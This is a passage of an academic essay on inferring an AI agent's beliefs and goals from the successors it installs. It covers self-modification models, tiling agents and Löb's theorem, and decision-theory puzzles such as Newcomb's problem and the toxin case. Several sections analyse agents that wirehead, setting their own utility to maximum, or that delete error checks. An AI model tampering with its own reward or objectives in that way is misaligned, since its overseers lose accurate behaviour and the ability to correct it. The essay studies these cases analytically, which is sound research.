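None of these papers gives observers a test for telling learning from replacement, but their principles suggest one. Value covers every set of probabilities the expert might have had, and Briggs's D_r covers every way the agent might have reached a credence of r. An observer of O should likewise ask what O would have done if P had produced something else.

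Suppose O thinks that P might also have a bug that would make it output S-flood, a procedure that gives rain a probability of 0.99 for no good reason.

| P's output | O's probability of this output | Successor's probability of rain | O's probability of rain given this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-rain | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S-dry | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S-flood | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

P outputs S-rain, and O installs it. At least three different agents could have done this:

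- A careful O installs S-rain or S-dry but checks for S-flood and rejects it. Any change of opinion it would accept is one that it already regarded as justified, so the observer can say that it learns from P.
- A credulous O installs anything. It wouldn't want its successor to handle every decision, because S-flood would buy a rain ticket for 0.95 that O expects to be worth 0.5. But it would reach a credence of exactly 0.9 only after S-rain, so D₀.₉ is still zero. The observer can treat this installation as learning, while recognising that S-flood would have been a replacement.
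- A stubborn O installs S-rain even if P outputs something else. It would end up at 0.9 in every case, and its probability of rain averaged over all those cases is 0.5, so D₀.₉ is 0.4. It happens to have evidence for its new credence, but it would have had the same credence without that evidence. The observer shouldn't say that it learned from P.

All three do the same thing in the actual run, so the observer can distinguish them only by asking how the agent would have reached the successor's credence after other outputs, and how likely O thought rain was across all those cases. The closer that probability is to the successor's credence, the stronger the case for treating that credence as O's updated belief.

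P is a fully specified program that will never output anything else, so she can't test this by waiting for a different output. She could give a copy of O a forged output and see whether it installs it. As long as the copy can't detect the forgery, it should respond as O would have to a real output. She could also offer O tickets in advance that are void unless P produces a particular output. She could then infer O's conditional beliefs from the prices it accepts, if money is worth the same to O in every case.

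The test compares S with O's opinion of P, which may be wrong. An agent convinced that the drug LSQ reveals hidden truths would pass the test, take the drug and conclude that it could fly. The observer could still attribute a single set of beliefs to the agent before and after it takes the drug, including the disastrous belief that LSQ reveals hidden truths.

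## What the choice of a successor shows about the original's goals

So far the observer has mostly taken O's goal as given and used O's choices to infer its beliefs. But people also infer goals from actions, and installing a successor is an action. When a chess player takes up a new opening, we suppose she expects to win games with it. An observer might likewise suppose that O installed S because S does what O wants, and so infer O's goals from S's behaviour. Whether the observer can do this depends on how O evaluated the change.

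### Self-modification as an action

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) made self-modification part of every action. At each step, their agent chooses what to do in the world and which policy will choose its next action. To stay as it is, it chooses its current policy again. In a second version, the agent chooses a utility function instead of a policy, and from then on acts optimally for that function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

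One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its own utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let u_t be its utility function now, u_{t+1} the one it will have after the action, π the policy it is evaluating and π_{t+1} the policy that the action installs. V is the value of everything that follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

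- The hedonistic agent maximises E[u_{t+1} + γV^π]. It scores each outcome with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent maximises E[u_t + γV_t^π]. It keeps its current utility function as the standard, but assumes that π will go on making its choices whatever it installs.
- The realistic agent maximises E[u_t + γV_t^{π_{t+1}}]. It also keeps its current standard, and it expects the installed policy to make the later choices.

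A hedonistic agent provably does best by immediately setting its utility function to 1 and keeping it there. This gives it a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the maximum for any policy. The same holds even if the agent correctly foresees how its later selves will act.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It gives the same value to two policies that do the same things in the world and differ only in what they install, so it may wreck its own decision procedure for no reason.

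A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal installs only successors that choose equally well, judged by its *first* utility function. Suppose a successor S would choose badly after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so installing S has lower expected utility than staying the same, and the agent won't do it. The same argument then applies to any successor that S might install. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology. But their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas earlier work had shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself.

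### A forecaster with four options

In an invented two-day example, the three agents all modify themselves, but in different ways. O scores between 0 and 1 each day for the accuracy of its weather forecasts, and its utility function is that score. On the first day it has four options:

- Keep its procedure and score 0.6 on both days.
- Upgrade, which takes up part of the first day. O scores 0.4, and its successor scores 0.9 on the second day.
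- Patch itself by deleting its error checks. This frees memory and raises the first day's score to 0.8, but the successor scores only 0.2.
- Content itself with a utility function that always equals 1. O scores 0.5 on the first day, and its successor, which has no reason to forecast, scores 0.

| Option | Actual scores | Realistic total | Ignorant total | Hedonistic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
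| Upgrade | 0.4 and 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Patch | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Content | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The realistic agent adds up the actual scores, so it chooses to upgrade. The ignorant agent expects its present procedure to score 0.6 on the second day whatever it does on the first, so it chooses the patch. The hedonistic agent makes the same mistake about the second day, but it scores both days with the utility function it will have after the change, so it chooses to make itself content.

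This example differs from the original model in two ways. First, Everitt and colleagues let an agent combine any action with any modification, so their ignorant agent would have no reason to prefer the patch. Here it prefers the patch only because the patch comes with a better first day. Second, their theorem assumes that the first policy is already optimal, which rules out the upgrade. Such an agent could install a faster version of itself, but not a better forecaster. The theorem therefore never quite applies to an O that runs P in the hope of finding a better way to choose.

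### What the observer must already know

If the observer knows that O is realistic and sees it upgrade, S's accurate forecasts are good evidence that O wanted accuracy. If O is ignorant and installs the patch, the same reasoning misleads her. A realistic O would prefer the patch to keeping its procedure only if it cared less about the second day. If it counts that day at γ times the first, it needs

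0.8 + 0.2γ ≥ 0.6 + 0.6γ,

which means that γ is at most 0.5. She would conclude that O cares at most half as much about tomorrow as about today. In fact it cares about both days equally and didn't foresee that another procedure would make tomorrow's forecasts.

No discount rate explains why O would rewrite itself to be content, because keeping its procedure scores higher on both days. An observer would have to suppose that O wanted something other than accuracy, such as satisfaction. That describes a hedonistic agent fairly well, but she would miss that O had been scoring itself on accuracy until then. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed for irrational agents in general, she can't infer O's goal without assuming something about how O chooses actions to pursue it.

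She may not be sure whether O is a realistic or an ignorant planner. Suppose O wanted either accurate forecasts or alarming ones, and it installed a successor that always predicts storms. A realistic O would certainly install this successor if it wanted alarm and never if it wanted accuracy. An ignorant O, with nothing else at stake, might install it half the time in either case. If she thinks O is realistic with probability 0.6 and ignorant with probability 0.4, the probability of the installation is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if O wanted alarm and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it wanted accuracy, a likelihood ratio of four to one in favor of alarm. If she thinks O is realistic with probability only 0.2, the ratio falls to three to two.

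She also needs to know which successors O could have installed, since a poor S may have been the best available. And she needs to know what O expected of S, because an O that mistook the patch for the upgrade would install the patch for the sake of accuracy. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on which modifications it makes. If others reward O for running S, as they might when S serves as a commitment, O may install an S whose actions it wouldn't otherwise want.

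Even with all this in place, S's behaviour shows only what O was willing to accept. If S always writes its forecasts in blue ink, O may not have cared about the ink. The utility function in S's code may also differ from O's. A realistic O could give S the contrived function U_π, which rewards only following π, if that policy suited O's own goal. The theorem covers any sequence of observations, but only the actions that the agent and its successors actually choose. If the observer tests S from a position that it would never have moved into, S may therefore act badly even though O chose it well.

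### Approximations that look like goals

Judging every change by the current utility function can be a mistake. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and doesn't know whether its owner is at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to a utility function that rewards going home and one that rewards going to work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the owner is subtracts 0.05. By the drone's current weights, either destination is worth 0.5 whether or not it looks first, so it shouldn't look. If it uses the weights it will have after looking, it expects 0.95, so it looks.

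Fixed rules determine which observations may change this drone's weights, so it isn't hedonistic in the way the chess agent was. According to the post, a utility function that changes with the history under such rules is just another utility function of the history. The observer can therefore ascribe a single goal to the drone throughout, which is to take the sandwich to wherever its owner is. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose utility function itself changes as it learns will want a successor that has stopped learning. Such a successor would preserve O's values as they stood on the day it was installed, so the observer couldn't tell from it what O would have come to value.

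The same post describes an agent that approximates its goal by looking only N steps ahead. At the next step it will want to look only N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, and so on. Suppose O considers three years at a time, counting the current one, and in year 3 it can give up 2 units to get 5 in year 4. In year 1, O can see the loss but not the gain. In year 2, a successor with a full three-year view would see the gain and plan to make the trade. O therefore prefers a successor that considers only years 2 and 3, which will turn down a net gain of 3.

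By year 3, the observed agent ignores everything after the end of the year. O foresaw each change and judged it by the standard it was using, so it met both conditions for treating S as evidence of O's goal. But S reveals that standard, which only approximated the goal.

A comment under the post compares this agent with a hedonist who really cares only about the next three years. He plans to spend all of a loan that he won't have to repay for three years. Then he realises that in two years he will care about the following three years and be miserable about the repayments. The best plan for his current goal therefore includes a way to stop his future self from worrying. The hedonist and the limited planner would choose the same kind of successor, although the three-year limit is part of the hedonist's goal and only a shortcut for the planner.

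To tell them apart, the observer has to find out why O stopped at three years. If its designer chose the limit to save computing time, and would have chosen a longer one for a faster computer, the limit is an approximation. Asking O which successor it prefers won't help, because an agent using the approximation would see a longer view as a change of values.

### Approving a successor by proof

In the forecasting example, O could predict how well each successor would do. An agent that wants a successor more intelligent than itself can't predict the successor's choices in detail, because if it could, it would have little need of the successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Fallenstein and Soares, discusses how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

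Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied this problem for agents that reason by logical proof, in a 2013 draft for the same institute. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, describes "tiling" agents as ones that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

Suppose O and S each take an action only when they can prove that it is safe using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. O knows that S will take only actions that Peano arithmetic proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, O must also prove that any action Peano arithmetic proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it also proves φ. So if O could prove that its proofs of safety were always right, it could prove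 that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", and add the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that φ isn't provable from the old axioms, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. This means the old axioms rule out φ being false, and so prove φ.

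*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, another online post, shows how this affects the choice of a successor. A program X has to answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. X can look up whether Peano arithmetic proves any given sentence.

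A natural rule for X is to say yes to chocolate and accept Y only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, this X is a winner, but it rejects an exact copy of itself because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that X is a winner. Suppose it could, and let N be a program that always refuses chocolate. Peano arithmetic would then prove that anything X accepts is a winner, and hence that if N is provably a winner, N is a winner. By Löb's theorem, it would also prove that N is a winner, which is false.

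#### What the escapes give up

X could accept no successors, or only programs with the same source code, but then it could never improve. It could also accept successors that use weaker axioms. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that an agent can trust only reasoners strictly weaker than itself. A chain of successors would then have to use weaker axioms at each step, much as the limited planner's view got shorter every year. Limiting the length of proofs may not help either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

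X might instead compare itself with Y, and accept Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves that if X is a winner, Y is too. This rule accepts every program. If X accepts Y, then by the definition of a winner, X can't be one unless Y is. So the sentence X needs to prove follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem it is provable for every Y.

The post's own solution counts the steps to losing. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and the same reasoning applies to any number of steps. This X accepts itself, some modified versions of itself and every provable winner.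 But X still can't prove that it is a winner, because the argument relies on Peano arithmetic proving only truths.

A commenter relayed a different rule, under which Y must provably say yes to chocolate and accept only successors that X would accept. Y can therefore be stricter than X about successors, but not more permissive.

#### Whether O believes that S is reliable

If O uses proofs in this way, it might refuse to install even a copy of itself, so the observer can't infer from its refusal to install S that O thinks S is unreliable. If O accepts S under the step-counting rule, the observer can ascribe to O only the belief that S is no closer to failing than O is, not the belief that S is reliable.

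Yet O acts on its own proofs without hesitation, as if it believed they were always right. She could infer from these ordinary actions that O believes Peano arithmetic is reliable, but its choice of successors suggests that it lacks this belief. She can account for both by ascribing to O a belief in each conclusion it has proved but no general belief about the conclusions it might prove. People rarely need this distinction, because someone who relied on every result from a calculator would normally say that the calculator was reliable.

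Probabilistic agents may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, report Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The observer can test for trust in this sense, but only for the modifications she offers.

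Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If a policy's utility depends only on outward behaviour, self-modification can't help, because the agent could choose a policy that does the same things without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

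In their more realistic version, the agent chooses each action separately. It doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility by its own calculation. They prove that, under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that a modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent expects at least as much utility from its later choice as it would if it knew what the best choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

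*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by some amount, the final result is off by the same amount. To eliminate the error, the agent would still need to improve its estimates through learning. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* suggests a source for such estimates. An agent with limited resources can't compute what it would do with more, but it could learn a model of itself and use that to evaluate improvements. An observer could then ascribe to O a degree of belief, learned from experience, that S is reliable.

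### Small errors over many successors

A real O will sometimes choose a slightly worse successor than it could have. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended Everitt and colleagues' model to agents like this. They asked how much value an agent could lose, by its original standard, after t steps in which it was free to modify itself. If the agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

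min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss that begins t − 1 steps from now counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today can tolerate a much larger loss later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a loss of 0.01 at step 1, about 0.24 at step 31 and about 1.9 at step 51. By step 67, the loss given by the formula exceeds 10, the most that an agent can achieve, so the agent may have lost everything.

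Errors in what the agent knows don't compound in this way. If it optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is 0.2 at every step. If its beliefs are off by 0.01, the bound is about 1.65. In both cases, being able to modify itself doesn't make the agent's worst case any worse, because it never installs a successor that it judges to be worse.

If an observer thinks that O makes small mistakes in its choices, she should therefore give less weight to the behaviour of a distant successor. The first successor may be good evidence of O's goals even if the sixty-seventh is no evidence. If O makes mistakes only in its beliefs, a late successor can still be evidence of its goals, as long as she allows for what O believed. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that an actual agent may deteriorate much more slowly. They also assume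 that nobody corrects the agent.

### Building a successor and staying the same

The models of Everitt and of Tětek both separate self-modification from actions on the outside world. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent inside its world, since there is no clear boundary between the agent and its environment. Scott Garrabrant goes further and argues that for such an agent, building a successor and persisting through time are the same problem, and that its future self is just another part of the environment. He regards the view that they differ as dualistic, a term that *Embedded Agency* applies to agents like Alexei, who stand outside their world. He says people feel a difference because they find it much easier to change over time than to clone themselves and change the clone, but he doesn't think this difference is fundamental.

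We can test Garrabrant's claim on the forecaster. Suppose that instead of upgrading, O could build a new machine that runs the upgraded procedure, and then shut itself down. If the scores are still 0.4 and 0.9, a realistic O values this option at 1.3, the same as the upgrade, because its utility function counts only accurate forecasts, regardless of who makes them. The observer learns the same thing about O's goal from either choice, so the claim holds for this agent.

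The claim is harder to apply to a hedonistic O. It wants its own later selves to be satisfied, so the value of building a contented machine and shutting down depends on whether the machine counts as one of them. If it does, the option is worth 2.0, and if it doesn't, O gains nothing from the machine's contentment. The hedonistic value function doesn't settle whether the machine counts, because the model has only one agent. An O that wanted to make the forecasts itself raises the same difficulty. So Garrabrant's claim holds for goals about the world, but applying it to goals that refer to the agent also requires an account of which later things are the agent.

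Building a machine and persisting unchanged can also differ as evidence of O's goals, even when O values them equally. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses its next policy at every step, so staying the same is a choice. Most real agents persist by default. An O that runs unchanged for a year may never have considered an alternative, whereas an O that builds a machine has to decide what to put in it. An observer can therefore usually learn more about O's goals from the machine than from O's persistence.

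Demski and colleagues start from an agent at a single moment of decision, and treat an agent that lasts over time as a collection of such moments that we group under one identity. This avoids assuming that the earlier and later agents are the same. Trust can hold between two moments whether or not we group them together. Even if O trusts S completely, the observer could still count them as two agents with compatible goals.

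## Successors built to act against the original's beliefs

An agent may install a successor that it doesn't trust at all. Everitt and colleagues' model leaves out agents that others reward for installing particular successors. Such an agent can gain by installing a successor whose choices it regards as mistakes. An observer who infers beliefs and goals directly from the successor's choices may then attribute to the agent beliefs and goals that the original rejects, even though the original wanted the successor to make exactly those choices.

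### A drug and a vial of toxin

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case he called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he opens it within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family, because they could report his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. So the man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he complains of agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

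Parfit argued that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is not. He used the case to reject the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. The man would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but it is still irrational for him to beg someone to shoot his children.

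An observer could explain the drugged man's requests by supposing either that he wants his children dead or that he loves them as much as ever but chooses whatever serves that love worst, like the reversed planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Neither explanation fits the man before he took the drug. He wanted his children to live and would never have adopted the drugged man's judgement as his own, so the change fails Reflection, just as taking LSQ does.

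*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) presents a case without the drug. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will arrive by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink. The contract forbids hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or setting up penalties for not drinking.

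You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. Kavka takes intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. On this view, you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you, any more than you can believe something just because believing it would benefit you. Planning to form the intention tonight and change your mind tomorrow doesn't work either, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

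An agent that can rewrite itself has another way to get the money, though the billionaire would surely ban it too. O could install a successor S that will drink. S must also refuse to reinstall O the next morning, when the money is already in the bank and reinstalling O would avoid a day's illness. If O expected S to reinstall it, installing S would only be an indirect way for O to plan to change its mind.

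Kavka notes that when the reasons to intend and the reasons to act diverge like this, the agent must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of its rationality, such as its correct belief that it needn't drink to be paid. O would face the same choice in designing S. It could build an S that wrongly believes it must drink to be paid, or an S that knows it needn't drink and does so anyway. An observer who sees only that S drinks can't tell which one O built.

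### Newcomb's problem before and after the rewrite

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, makes the difference easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. A clear box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the clear box behind, and nothing otherwise. He has already filled the boxes and left. The expected payoffs are

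- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

An evidential decision theorist, who prefers the act that would be the best news, takes only the opaque box. A causal decision theorist, who judges an act by what it causes, takes both. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Nothing the agent does now can change q, so taking both is always worth 1,000 more.

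Now let O be a causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself. If O can do this before the predictor examines it, the rewrite will help cause his prediction. Installing a procedure that takes one box is then worth 990,000 and staying the same is worth 11,000, so O should pay up to 979,000 for the rewrite. If O can rewrite itself only after he has filled the boxes, the rewrite can't change their contents and would only lose O the 1,000, so O should pay up to 1,000 to avoid it. O has the same goal and the same view of how the boxes work in both cases.

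Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a case in which such an agent would refuse to bind itself. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking wouldn't commit to giving it up, because the commitment wouldn't affect whether they have the lesion. O pays to bind itself only where binding has an effect, which suggests that its causal beliefs are sound.

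Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a causal decision theorist able to install any decision procedure would choose one that always takes the action that would have been best according to causal reasoning at the moment of the rewrite. *Son of CDT*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies this to Newcomb's problem. The successor S takes one box if the predictor examined S, but takes both if he examined the original O and worked out from O what S would do.

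The rewrite matters only if it influenced the prediction, and it can come first without doing so. Suppose a predictor copies O's code at six, O rewrites itself at seven, and the predictor uses the old copy to make his prediction at eight. The rewrite can't affect that prediction. S takes both boxes, and if he has predicted correctly, the opaque one is empty. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) gives the extreme case, in which the predictor makes his prediction before the agent is born. Even a causal decision theorist that can bind itself freely will be too late, so it takes both boxes and probably gets only 1,000.

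By O's reckoning, an S without this exception gives up 1,000 whenever someone has predicted its choice from O's old code. O will therefore include the exception if it gives such cases any probability at all and the exception takes no effort to write. If O is certain that such cases will never arise, it has no reason to include the exception and might install an S that takes one box everywhere.

### What an observer can ascribe to S

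Suppose the observer has seen S take one box and leave 1,000 dollars on the table. At least three explanations are open to her:

- **A false causal belief.** S reasons causally, as O did, but thinks that picking up the clear box would make the money in the opaque box disappear.
- **A different decision rule.** S knows that the contents are fixed. It may follow evidential decision theory, or it may follow functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose. A functional decision theorist asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects of the predictor's having modelled that same procedure.
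- **O's true beliefs and a commitment.** S believes what O believed about the boxes. But O built it to leave the clear box behind wherever O, at the time of the rewrite, would have wanted it to.

More tests distinguish them. In one, the boxes are transparent and S can see the million. In another, the predictor fills the boxes, then a coin toss decides which ones S gets, and the observer sells S a ticket that pays out if the opaque box is full.

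| Test | False causal belief | Evidential rule | Functional rule | O's beliefs and a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor examined S | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| The predictor examined only O, before the rewrite | One box | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| The predictor examined S, and S can see the million | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Price S will pay for the ticket | Depends on the toss | Same either way | Same either way | Same either way |

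The prediction made from O's old code is the most useful test of a commitment. The predictor may be as accurate as one who studied S, and the boxes may look the same. If S takes both boxes in this case but only one when the predictor studied S, the observer needs a reason for the difference, and the obvious one is that O couldn't influence predictions made from its old code. She could keep the false-belief explanation by attributing a stranger belief to S, that picking up the clear box empties the other only if the predictor looked at the code after seven o'clock. That would fit S's choices, but it makes the description longer only to fit them.

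The test is less conclusive if S takes one box. S might follow evidential or functional decision theory, or O might have made a commitment and left out the exception. The price O paid for the rewrite can help rule out some explanations. A functional decision theorist takes one box without having to bind itself, so if O wanted only money and paid half a million dollars to become a one-boxer, O wasn't a functional decision theorist.

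Blackmail gives the observer a similar test with higher stakes. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has O's original code and can release a virus that will cost O and himself 150 million dollars each unless O pays him 100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that O will pay. O could rewrite itself to refuse, but it reasons that the rewrite can't change his prediction, which comes from the old code. If O is sure that he will release the virus anyway, it would even pay up to 49 million to avoid the rewrite. O therefore prefers an S that pays blackmailers who hold O's old code and refuses those whose predictions depend on S. An observer who saw only the refusals might conclude that S didn't mind losing 150 million dollars.

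The observer can also look at what S builds. According to Arbital, every later successor keeps the date of the original rewrite as its cutoff. Suppose O installed S on Monday, a predictor copied S's code on Tuesday, and S built a further successor, T, on Wednesday. If S is carrying out O's commitment, T will take one box when the predictor relies on Tuesday's copy, because that copy was made after Monday. If S were an ordinary causal decision theorist, it would set T's cutoff at Wednesday, and T would take both boxes.

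A false belief may also be easy to lose. Parfit imagined a dying man who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, and who can keep the belief only if he forgets how he got it. Similarly, an S with a false belief about the boxes might lose it after reading the record of its own installation, while a committed S would already accept everything in that record.

The observer might also ascribe to S a belief about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a causal decision theorist who thinks that it may be the predictor's simulation. A simulated agent's choice causally affects whether the predictor fills the box. Suppose S cares about the real agent's money and gives probability p to being an accurate simulation. Taking one box then gains 1,000,000p and loses 1,000(1 − p), which is worthwhile if p is more than 1 in 1,001.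 This S needs no false belief about how boxes work, no new decision rule and no commitment. But it would also take one box when the prediction came from O's old code, because O turns into S and a predictor who simulates O will therefore simulate S too.

### Choosing by the original prior

A causal decision theorist has to rewrite itself in time to carry out the plan it would have wanted. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, as Demski and colleagues' agents do, does not need to, because it keeps choosing by its original prior. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Wei Dai first stated the idea, the algorithm responds to an input by looking for the output with the highest expected utility as judged from the start, without explicit Bayesian updating.

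His first example is counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, he gives it 1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this sees nothing to gain and refuses. An updateless agent pays.

An observer who mistook the payment for an ordinary bet would conclude that the agent still thought tails had a probability of at least 1/11, the point at which a 1,000-dollar prize makes up for a loss of 100. But the agent has seen the coin and knows that it landed heads. The observer can confirm this by offering the agent a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the coin landed tails. The updateless agent won't pay anything for it. Buying the ticket after seeing heads is a bad plan even by the original prior, since the plan loses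 money if the coin lands heads and has no effect if it lands tails.

This suggests how to tell beliefs from commitments. If nobody's treatment of the agent depends on its policy, its choices reflect what it now believes, given what it wants. If someone has predicted the agent's behavior, or might have, its choices may instead reflect what an earlier self would have wanted it to do. S's belief about the coin will show up in every plain bet she offers, while a commitment will show up only in the situations it covers.

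Updateless agents can learn as much as anyone else, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion under the online post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. For him, learning from an observation means reacting to it as your past self would have wanted. The post's author agreed, but replied that an agent still has to decide which information its actions should depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

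*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act. It has to choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it has to stop conditioning on its observations. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that even an updateless causal decision theorist would pay the researcher with the old code, because it would still treat his prediction as independent of its choice.

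#### A prior that S never held

S may have no reason to care about O's prior. Suppose O installs S after the coin has landed heads, and S knows this from its first moment, so it has never been uncertain about the coin. To act updatelessly, S would have to reconstruct an uncertainty it never had and give up 100 dollars because of it. O would have preferred an S that pays, but O could have built one. If it didn't, S makes no obvious mistake by choosing according to the only beliefs it has ever had.

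How convincing this argument is depends on whether S is a new agent. If S is a continuation of O, then O's prior was S's own, and refusing to pay looks like going back on a plan. If S is a different agent, it has no more duty to O's prior than to a stranger's. Any argument about which prior S ought to serve therefore assumes an answer to whether O and S are one agent, so the observer can't use it to settle that question. She can still find out which prior S actually serves by seeing whether it pays.

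P's output can serve as the coin. Before running P, O might learn that someone will ask for 100 dollars if the output is S-rain, and will give 1,000 dollars if it is S-dry, but only if S-rain would have paid. O assigns each output a probability of 0.5, so it values a plan to pay at 450 dollars. But P is a fixed program that always outputs S-rain, so the 1,000 dollars would never have been given. If S-rain pays, it gives up money because of a case that was logically impossible but that O hadn't ruled out.

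One commenter under the same post found this hard to accept and suggested that agents should update on computations but not on observations. S-rain would then refuse to pay for P's other output but still pay in the coin game. The post's author replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. He also doubted that all agents would agree to stop exploiting each other's computations.

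The prior may also change. A comment under *In defense of open-minded UDT* describes a version of updateless choice in which the agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to choose priors. Such an S could act on probabilities that O never held but would have accepted on reflection. To predict S, an observer would have to work out what O would have come to think, and O may have left little evidence of that.

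### Whether these cases refute reading beliefs off the successor

A critic could use these cases to argue that beliefs should never be read off S:

1. To read beliefs off the successor is to ascribe to the agent whatever beliefs best explain S's choices.
2. O can have good reason to install an S whose choices are best explained by a belief that O rejects.
3. O gets no evidence for this belief by installing S.
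4. An agent that rejects a belief, and gets no evidence for it, goes on rejecting it.
5. So reading beliefs off the successor can ascribe to an agent a belief that it rejects.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. The S that a causal decision theorist builds for Newcomb's problem seems to have a false belief only while the observer knows very little about S. Once she has seen how S deals with old predictions, coin tosses and tickets, the best explanation of its behavior is that it has true beliefs and a commitment. If she infers S's beliefs thoroughly, she will conclude that S shares O's view of the boxes. The premise does hold if O deliberately gave S a false belief, as it might to win the billionaire's million.

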